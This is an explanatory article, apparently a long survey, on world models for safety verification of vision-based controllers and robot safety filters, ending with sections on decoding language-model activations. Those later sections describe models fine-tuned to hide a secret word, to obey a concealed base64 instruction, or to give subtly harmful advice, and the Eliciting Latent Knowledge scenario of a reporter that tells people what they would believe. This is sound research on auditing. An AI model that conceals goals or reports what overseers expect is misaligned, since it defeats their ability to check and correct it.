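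The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging a pendulum upright and braking behind another car. For each small cell of starting states, the verifier tried to prove that the system would be in its goal region after 20 steps (10 for braking). They compared the verdicts with 100 runs per cell that used the simulator's own images. The method certified 85% to 97% of the cells where all 100 runs succeeded, and no cell where any run failed. The computations took 1.5 to 13.5 hours per task on 64 processor cores.

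When a GAN replaced the deterministic decoder, the figure was 76% for both the cart and the pendulum. On the other two tasks, the GAN version gave every cell the same label. Geng and colleagues describe that label as "unsafe", but their precision figures imply that it was "safe", so it is hard to tell what went wrong.

The deterministic decoder loses variety. A real camera's images from one position vary with the light and sensor noise, but the decoder produces a single, averaged version. The group concedes in a University of Florida announcement, *New preprint*, that its images became "a tiny bit less picture-perfect". Yet a revision of the paper reports squared pixel errors 3 to 17 times lower than the GAN's. Both can be true because an averaged image can have a low squared error without looking realistic, as with the murky traffic light.

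### A statistical bound on the gap

To account for whatever the decoder leaves out, Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no theory of why the model and reality differ. They ran the real system $k$ times from random starts, ran the model from the same starts, and recorded the largest gap in each pair of runs:

$$\delta_i = \max_t \|s_t - \hat s_t\|_1$$

The norm adds up the differences in all the state variables. The bound $\Delta$ is the gap with rank $\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the gaps from the $k$ runs are sorted from smallest to largest, where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest gap. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds $\Delta$ at most 5% of the time. The model's reachable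 set, enlarged by $\Delta$, therefore contains the real system's state with a probability of at least 95%.

In the taxiing example, a decoder without latent variables might narrow the steering range to between −2.4° and −1.8°. Suppose that calibration runs then give an error bound of 0.2 metres for position and 0.5° for heading. (Geng and colleagues use one number for all variables, but two are easier to follow here.)

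| Set of states | Position (m) | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.0° to 1.5° |
| Next step, random latent variables | 2.09 to 2.33 | −2.0° to 0.3° |
| Next step, no latent variables | 2.09 to 2.33 | −1.4° to −0.3° |
| The same, enlarged by the error bound | 1.89 to 2.53 | −1.9° to 0.2° |

If the aircraft had to stay within 2.4 metres of the centreline, the model would pass and the enlarged set would fail.

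In the cart and pole example, the goal was to keep the pole within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright, and $\Delta$ was 0.093. The model therefore had to keep the pole within 6.7° for the guarantee to carry over, which cut the share of successful cells that the method could certify from 85% to 13%. Without the control term in the training loss, $\Delta$ would have been 0.111. The GAN's bound was 1.472, several times larger than the goal region. Another version of the paper measures how far each real run strays outside the model's reachable set, instead of its distance from the model's run. This is less conservative, because a run that stays inside the set doesn't require enlarging it.

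A 95% guarantee is also weak for an aircraft. With $k$ runs, the lowest failure probability this method can certify is $1/(k+1)$, so certifying one in a million would take 999,999 runs of the real system. Those runs must also come from the conditions in which the system will be used, so a bound calibrated in dry weather does not apply in rain. The "real" system in these experiments was a simulator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a retitled revision of the paper, claims guarantees only for the model and leaves their transfer to the real system to future work.

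### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) argue in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a deterministic model omits the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. They restored the latent variables but made each one a physical condition with a stated range, such as the lighting. "All values of $z$" then means all conditions within those ranges. This is possible because a simulator can record the conditions along with every training image. In their decoder, the latent variables can only rescale and shift whole channels of the image, so the state alone determines the geometry of the scene. The proof lets the conditions change freely at every step, so it covers even lighting that flickers twenty times a second.

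These decoders are also small and fairly accurate. On unseen taxiing images, a decoder with 50,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for the 232,000-parameter generator from the original proof. On colour driving scenes, a decoder with 29,000 parameters scored 0.82 on structural similarity (1 means identical), while a GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.49.

The largest proofs are for a benchmark that Cai, Fan and Bak introduced, in which a car has to brake before a stationary obstacle. The grid has 10,000 cells and covers distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second.

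| Image model | Verification by | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The number of unsafe cells overstates the controller's faults, because no controller could stop in time from roughly 32% of the grid, even at the benchmark's maximum braking of 7.93 m/s². Much of the improvement over the earlier proof came from working backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to one, which settled 3,774 cells. Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed, and they estimate that the full colour proof would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

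Geng and colleagues called models with random latent variables "fundamentally ill-suited" to precise verification. The complete greyscale result suggests that this is too strong, since it was obtained with a GAN whose latent variables have no particular meaning. With enough computation and a better algorithm, the bounds can be tight enough. However, nobody knows which lighting or weather the greyscale proof covers, and more computation can't fix that.

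The need for a proof can also influence the choice of controller. For the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional perception network instead of the original, which uses attention (the central mechanism in transformers). The replacement misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. But in about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the replacement and only 10 with the original.

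Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their decoders on simulated images, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the decoders' images match those from a real camera. This affects proofs of safety more than discoveries of failure. An engineer can test a predicted failure by setting up the unsafe trajectory on the real system. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues (2026) in which failures found in a world model carried over to the real world. A proof of safety covers infinitely many trajectories, and no test drive can confirm it for images the decoder cannot generate.

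## Robots and cars that plan in a latent space

The taxiing controller reacts to one image at a time. Many newer robots plan ahead using a latent world model, a network that predicts how the robot's latents will change depending on what it does. An encoder $E$ turns the current observation $o_t$, such as camera images and joint angles, into a latent $z_t$. A transition model $f$ then predicts the next latent for a possible action $a_t$:

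$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

Feeding each prediction back into $f$ gives a forecast for a whole sequence of actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a typical planner to steer a ball through a simulated maze towards a goal specified by an image. The planner encodes the goal image, samples 300 sequences of five actions, and searches for one whose predicted latents lead to the goal's latent. It executes those five actions, then starts again. The planner doesn't need images of the future, but a decoder can turn the predicted latents into images for inspection.

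### Training with or without a decoder

Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, trains a decoder together with the encoder and the transition model, so the latents have to retain enough information to reconstruct the camera image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun advocates, have no decoder and are trained only to make the predicted latent match the one the encoder computes from the next observation. DINO-WM keeps a pretrained image encoder fixed and learns to predict its outputs.

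The case against a decoder is that a planner doesn't need most of what is in an image. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldRFT* that training for reconstruction produces generic latents that suit planning badly. The "world decoder" in their driving model outputs the next latent rather than an image. On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, 0.05% of the model's planned routes would have led to a collision, compared with 0.30% for an earlier model, LAW. This is weak evidence about decoders, because LAW also predicts latents instead of images. WorldRFT adds a network that supplies 3D information and a round of reinforcement learning that penalises collisions, and either could explain the improvement. The car also never drove the planned routes in this test.

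The main reason to keep the decoder is that a model trained only to predict latents can succeed by encoding every image as the same vector. JEPAs therefore need additional training objectives. The maze model, for example, is also trained so that the action can be inferred from the latents before and after a movement. This preserves information about the ball, which the actions move, but probably does little to preserve information about a stationary obstacle. A decoder's training loss does penalise a missing obstacle, though the penalty is small because the obstacle covers only a few pixels.

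The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends using images for visual control or evaluation, physical variables for explicit physical interactions, and latents where the robot can judge its progress without pixels. Engineers can still train a decoder for a model built without one, but like the decoders for frozen image encoders, it will have to substitute made-up detail for whatever the encoder discarded.

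### A filter against spilled sweets

A latent safety filter monitors the actions that a robot's controller proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for hazards such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A spill is easy to see in a photograph, even though a soft bag full of sweets would be extremely difficult to model with equations.

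They first train a failure classifier $\ell(z)$, a probe whose output should be positive for safe latents and negative for failures. Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z))$$

where the margin $\delta > 0$ prevents the classifier from scoring everything as zero.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. To find the states from which a spill has become unavoidable, the researchers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, and apply it to the latents:

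$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

The value $V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score from now on if the robot acts as safely as it can. Suppose a robot is lifting the bag by its closed end, with $\ell = 0.6$, and can either slow down or keep pulling. Slowing down leads to a state with $V = 0.5$. If it keeps pulling, nothing has fallen out at the next step ($\ell = 0.4$), but the sweets are already sliding, and even the best action from there leads to a state with $V = -0.3$. The state reached by pulling therefore has $V = \min(0.4, -0.3) = -0.3$, so the robot will spill the sweets whatever it does next, although the classifier still scores that state as safe.

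The override rule compares the value after the proposed action with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(f(z, a_{\text{task}})) > \epsilon \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action that a learned safety policy chooses to keep $V$ as high as possible. With the threshold of 0.3 that the researchers used on a real robot, the filter would allow slowing down and block further pulling. The real robot's latent has 98,304 numbers, far too many to calculate $V$ exactly, so the researchers approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This meant the robot didn't have to spill more sweets to learn the filter.

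### How well the filter worked

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. The car's state has only three numbers, so they could compute the correct answer on a grid. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter with access to the true position had error rates of 1.1% and 0.8%, respectively. The latent filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for the other filter. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the latent filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

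In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after they had fallen. The researchers compared the filter over 50 starting positions with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation.

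| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real robot, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories with a bag of Skittles: 1,000 with random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They labelled the failures by hand. They trained a deliberately bad controller on demonstrations in which people lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled only one sweet. A competent controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The results are encouraging, but samples of 15 runs are small.

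The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags well but the transition model predicted that they would move like Skittles bags. They acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the approximation of $V$ can all be wrong. A later version, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), adjusts actions smoothly instead of switching to a different policy, and another, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running.

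### Hazards that are missing from the latent

The filter can only work if the latent contains information about the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. With a colour camera and a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, it failed to do so in 85% of trials.

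They measured how much information the latents carry about overheating with the same kind of bound as for decoded images, but calculated it from a probe's loss. With colour images, the latents accounted for 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for thermal images. Plain accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, because the probe on colour images was right 87% of the time. Its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally.

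A decoder was useful here during training. The researchers gave a new model only colour images but required its latents to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images still contained no more information about the temperature (the measure was 15%), and the filter intervened at more variable temperatures, often unnecessarily early. It had learned that lifting the pan helps but could not tell when this was necessary. A thermal image decoded from this model would therefore be an unreliable guide to the temperature, even though learning to reconstruct such images had made the robot safer.

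In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can see spilled rice but can't see beforehand whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with an added touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set thresholds that would let through about 12% of spills. With these thresholds, both versions spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle, which suggests that calibration can compensate for missing information. But the camera-only robot became much less useful, because it refused to pour from an empty bottle 82% of the time, compared with 40% for the version with touch.

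A latent can also omit a hazard that is clearly visible in the camera images. Mootz and colleagues added a visible block to the maze and created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action hit the block in one scene and was safe in the other. The planner's encoder, trained without an image decoder, gave the two scenes in a pair almost identical latents, typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as latents from different pairs. If two latents are exactly equal, a safety filter has to treat both scenes alike, and no decoder can show the block in the right place for both.

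A filter on these latents made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. After safety labels were added to the world model's training, the filter told only 10% of the pairs apart. A separate small encoder, trained on the safety labels alone, told 86% apart. The researchers calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Latent used by the filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
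|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Same, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the first accepted more than 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The target is an average over all hazards, including collisions with the maze's fixed walls, which a filter can avoid using only the ball's position and speed. Anyone relying on such a guarantee therefore needs the rate for each kind of hazard. The experiment used one simulated maze and trained each of the first two latents only once, so it doesn't show how often encoders discard obstacles.

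Mootz and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only labelled data. They divide the latents and actions into cells of similar cases. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j > 0} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

To block every hazard in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains a hazard. It therefore refuses at least the safe actions in those cells, and the overlap is their share of all safe actions. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on the number of cells, but the separate encoder also had by far the lowest overlap with half or twice as many.

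A latent can contain a quantity that a probe fails to find, as in the Othello experiments. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes recovered drag poorly from a world model's latents, yet the model's forecasts of gliding motion depended systematically on drag. Comparing pairs of scenes, as in the maze, is a better test because it doesn't assume how the latent encodes the information.

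### Traffic rules as boundaries in latent space

Some hazards are easier to describe in words than to label by hand. For example, whether a car is failing to let an ambulance pass or to stop for a school bus depends on the whole scene. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can judge this, but they typically take 200 to 800 milliseconds per image. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such a model only during training. It judged every tenth frame of simulated drives, and they assumed that each verdict held for the next nine frames, or almost a second. They then trained a small classifier, which runs ten times per second, to reproduce the verdicts from a world model's latents.

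The tests covered emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses. In familiar kinds of scene, the classifier identified 94.4% of unsafe frames, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5-mini judging each frame directly. In scenes with a different appearance and only ten training clips each, the classifier identified 87.4% and GPT-5-mini 89.7%. The classifier's overall accuracy was lower than GPT-5-mini's in both settings, at 89.5% against 94.1% in the familiar scenes and 81.3% against 84.8% in the others.

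Its detection rate is high partly because it raises the alarm more readily. In the familiar emergency-vehicle scenes, the published accuracy and detection rates imply that it flagged about 25% of safe frames, compared with under 2% for GPT-5-mini. Frequent false alarms would be a nuisance in a car, although ordinary driving may produce fewer than these staged scenes.

The classifier's forecasts also differ from Nakamura and colleagues' reachability calculation, which uses the minimum safety score. Cheng and colleagues predict the next 50 latents and add up their safety scores, giving less weight to later ones. This can hide a short but serious violation. Without the weighting, for example, 45 frames scoring +1 and five scoring −3 would add up to +30, while the minimum would be −3. A more basic limitation is that the boundary in latent space reproduces the vision-language model's judgements,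 so it can also reproduce systematic mistakes in how that model interprets a rule.

### Latents in physical units

Another approach is to make the latents readable from the start. Peper and colleagues propose reserving parts of the latent for particular purposes, such as the vehicle's own motion or its interactions with other vehicles. Training should use whatever physical information is available, even if it is only a range for the position. The latents should also change in step with the world. If $g$ is the change in the latent that corresponds to a change $h$ in the image, then

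$$E(h(o)) = g(E(o))$$

For example, shifting a spacecraft sideways in the image should change its position coordinate by the matching amount and leave its angle unchanged. An engineer could then compare each coordinate with a sensor reading, which is a more direct check than looking at a decoded picture.

Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a pole balanced on a cart, and found that each improved predictions of the physical state. They also split the image decoder into three smaller ones to make verification easier. This worked well for the cart. For the lander, the split reduced the parameters from about 361,000 to 78,000, but the decoded images' structural similarity to the originals fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

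Someone has to choose the physical variables, which can be difficult. Position and angle are enough for a lander, and temperature would be an obvious choice for the wax. But there is no obvious short list of variables for a bag of sweets, which is why Nakamura and colleagues learned the latents from images.

### Prediction and assurance

Zou, of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, argues that good predictions from a world model are not enough for safety assurance, because the model usually leaves out the assumptions, causal relations and operating limits behind the safety argument. The perception system, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may also each define the same operating limit differently.

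In the M&M's experiment, the filter depended on the new bag moving like the old one, but this assumption was not explicit in either the latent or the failure classifier. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might have detected the new bag, but the black tablecloth was also unfamiliar, and the filter worked with it. As Zou points out, a system has to detect a change and also determine how it affects safety.

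*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicit model of the conditions for safe operation, including their causal relations and uncertainties, and illustrates it with hazard analysis for autonomous driving. In the sweets example, such a model could link the bag's stiffness to its motion, and its motion to the risk of a spill. It could also include the range of stiffness that the tests covered.

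The best reply from work on world models is that the models can learn more than correlations. Of the 1,300 trajectories with the Skittles bag, 1,000 used random movements. Nothing in the scene influences which random action the robot takes, so the model can learn what the actions cause, as in a randomised experiment. This is a strong answer for the robot's own actions, but it doesn't cover stiffness or lighting, which nobody varied at random. Researchers could in principle collect data with those varied at random too.

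Calibration partly meets the demand for stated limits because it gives an error rate and the assumption behind it, that future cases resemble the calibration data. That assumption can fail quickly. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, but a planner chooses its actions deliberately. They leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

A causal model written by engineers has a different weakness, because it contains only the variables they thought of. Zou regards prediction and assurance as complementary, and engineers can test a learned model to discover what the causal model should include. After the M&M's spills, an engineer would know to add the bag's stiffness and measure how much stiffness the filter can tolerate.

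## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. A language model's latents could encode almost anything that comes up in a text, so a decoder that accepts a latent and any question about it in plain English would be much more convenient. Researchers call the task of answering such questions LatentQA, and they usually call a language model's latent at one layer and one token an activation. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to do this task in *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in December 2024).

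### Training a model to read activations

The method uses a target model, whose activations the researchers want to understand, and a decoder, which starts as a copy of the target. Suppose the target receives the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Training on this example takes four steps:

1. The researchers run the target on the prompt and record its activations at layer 15, in this case only at the words of the question about the sky.
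2. Another language model, which can read the whole prompt, writes a question and answer about the target's behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
3. The decoder receives a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question. The researchers replace the placeholders' vectors at the decoder's first layer with the recorded activations.
4. They adjust the decoder's weights so that it gives "Like a pirate" a higher probability.

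The activations at "Imagine you are a pirate" encode those words almost directly, so a decoder that received them could learn to copy the words. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld these activations in some examples. The decoder can still answer questions about the instruction because attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at "sky" also depend on the pirate instruction.

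The researchers trained the decoder on 16,732 examples and tested whether it could uncover a hidden system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The prompt told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the full text of the conversation, including the target's replies. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. On an easier list that included fictional characters and politicians, its lead was 2.7 points. In one conversation, the target's replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder's answer correctly pointed to Shannon.

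The activations contained information that the conversation did not, but the answer was still in the target's input because the target had read the system prompt. Other researchers have also had mixed results with the method. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.

### Activation oracles

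Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider range of questions, hoping that they would then handle questions unlike any in training. They call these decoders activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder per activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at the placeholder:

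$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ gives the added vector the same length as $h$. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, the formula adds $(0, 5)$ and gives $(3, 9)$. The result is the same for $v = (0, 2)$. One oracle can therefore handle activations of very different sizes, but it gets no information about their size.

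The training mix had about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before or after? | The original text |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that read the system prompt |

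Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many training examples as they like. It also seems to teach skills that carry over to other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training mixes of 400,000 examples, and the mix with 60% context prediction did better on most tests than the mix with none. Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

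### Secret words and bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on models trained to keep a secret. Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to play the game Taboo. Each copy has its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and gives hints about the word but never states it. Karvonen and colleagues asked the model for its word, got a harmless reply, and then gave the activations to the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

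The word appears nowhere in the prompt, so recovering the text would not help the oracle. This makes its 21% accuracy more impressive, but an auditor would still get a wrong word about four times in five. The results also depend heavily on which activations the oracle receives. It scored 21% with activations from every token of the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues got better results using only the token that opens the assistant's turn.

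In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model received an instruction in base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. The model obeyed the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In this test, however, an auditor could do better without looking inside the model, by using prompts that trick it into disclosing the instruction.

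To test for harmful fine-tuning, the researchers trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, to make the change less obvious. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described these differences, and an agent based on GPT-5 used the descriptions to investigate the models and guess what the training was about. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5.

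The average score was 2, which means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method, which requires tuning for each task, scored the same. Karvonen and colleagues consider 2 close to the maximum, because only one of the six models showed misalignment beyond its own topic (in 18% of its answers to test questions). This seems too generous, because the models still gave bad advice on their own topics, and an answer earns a 3 if it names the topic and hints that something is wrong. An auditor who learns only that a model has had extra training on finance has a useful lead, but might well conclude that the developer was building a banking assistant.

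The oracles in these tests started as copies of the models before the secrets or bad advice were added. An auditor may not have such a version, especially if the flaw arose early in training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles trained on the activations of Taboo models. These oracles could find the secret word but had learned to withhold it, as the Taboo models do.

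### The diamond and the camera

An oracle is trained only on questions that someone or something can answer by reading the text. A safety auditor is more interested in questions that nobody can answer that way. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why training on the first kind of question might not produce honest answers to the second.

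"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent both the theft and the tampering in its latents, while the owner sees only a video with a diamond in it.

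The owner therefore trains a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's latent. People supply the correct answers for training, but only for cases where they are sure. A reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the latent and reports it. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

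| Situation | Video shows | A person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training uses only cases like the top two rows. If $R$ is the reporter, $z_i$ a latent, $q_i$ a question and $y_i$ the person's answer, training minimises

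$$\sum_{i} \text{loss}\big(R(z_i, q_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The person's answer is true in every training case, so both reporters give the same outputs and have the same loss. More data of the same kind would not separate them. Adding tampered cases that fool the labellers would make things worse, because the labellers would answer "yes" and training would penalise the direct translator for being right.

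Something other than the training data therefore has to favour the direct translator. Simplicity might, since the predictor has already located the diamond. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a powerful predictor might represent the world in terms so foreign to us that translating them is harder than modelling a person. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't establish that ordinary training produces human simulators. It does mean that a model with high accuracy on questions people can check could be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

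No general solution has emerged since. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting correct answers from models on tasks too hard for people to supervise. Some methods use no labels, and others train on easy cases in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The researchers built datasets around three realistic difficulties, and no method reliably did well on all three.

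Activation oracles can take a similar shortcut by recovering the text from the activation and answering as any reader would. Barez and colleagues warn about this shortcut, which is called text inversion. It fits the training data well because someone reading the text could have answered almost every training question. But it is easier to detect than a human simulator because researchers can construct cases in which the text and the activation should lead to different answers.

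### Taking the activations away

The simplest test is to remove the activations and see whether the answers get worse. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a benchmark that earlier papers used to evaluate text decoders. The target model reads a phrase that mentions, for example, a country or an athlete, and the decoder has to name the country's currency or the athlete's sport. The baseline is an ordinary copy of the model that receives the phrase and the question as text. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

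| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token (LatentQA decoder) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text, without activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as either decoder. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a decoder has learned anything about the target beyond its input.

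Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion was possible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model along with the question. For Llama, this two-stage procedure also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for the LatentQA decoder to work this way internally, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

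A decoder that is a language model can answer from its own knowledge as well as from the target's activations. To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. They then had decoders answer questions about each person from the target's activations. When the invented facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA decoder named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and the decoders' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With entirely fictional names and attributes, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

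They also reversed the experiment, training the decoder but not the target on the fictional facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the target's activations could not contain these facts. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possible answers, but those guesses also came from the decoder, not from the target's activations.

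Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled test with their oracles and got somewhat better results. Using only activations from "My name is" followed by the name, oracles for open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, reached 35%. They also offer a partial explanation for the low scores. The fine-tuned target models could state the facts more than 80% of the time when asked open questions but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so the activations at a name may not encode the facts robustly enough for any decoder to do much better.

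The decoder can add its own reasoning to its answers, as well as its own facts. In a post about activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might make that inference itself and present it as the target's belief.

### Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

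The secret-word and fine-tuning tests involve models with one artificial change. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on questions closer to those a safety researcher would ask about an ordinary model, mostly using Qwen3-32B. They did the work through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong. Across 77 queries about written-out reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic, a language model judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. The specific answers often contained invented details. For one problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's description of the subject was wildly incorrect. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target model had written any part of them, the oracle kept returning 10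 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369.

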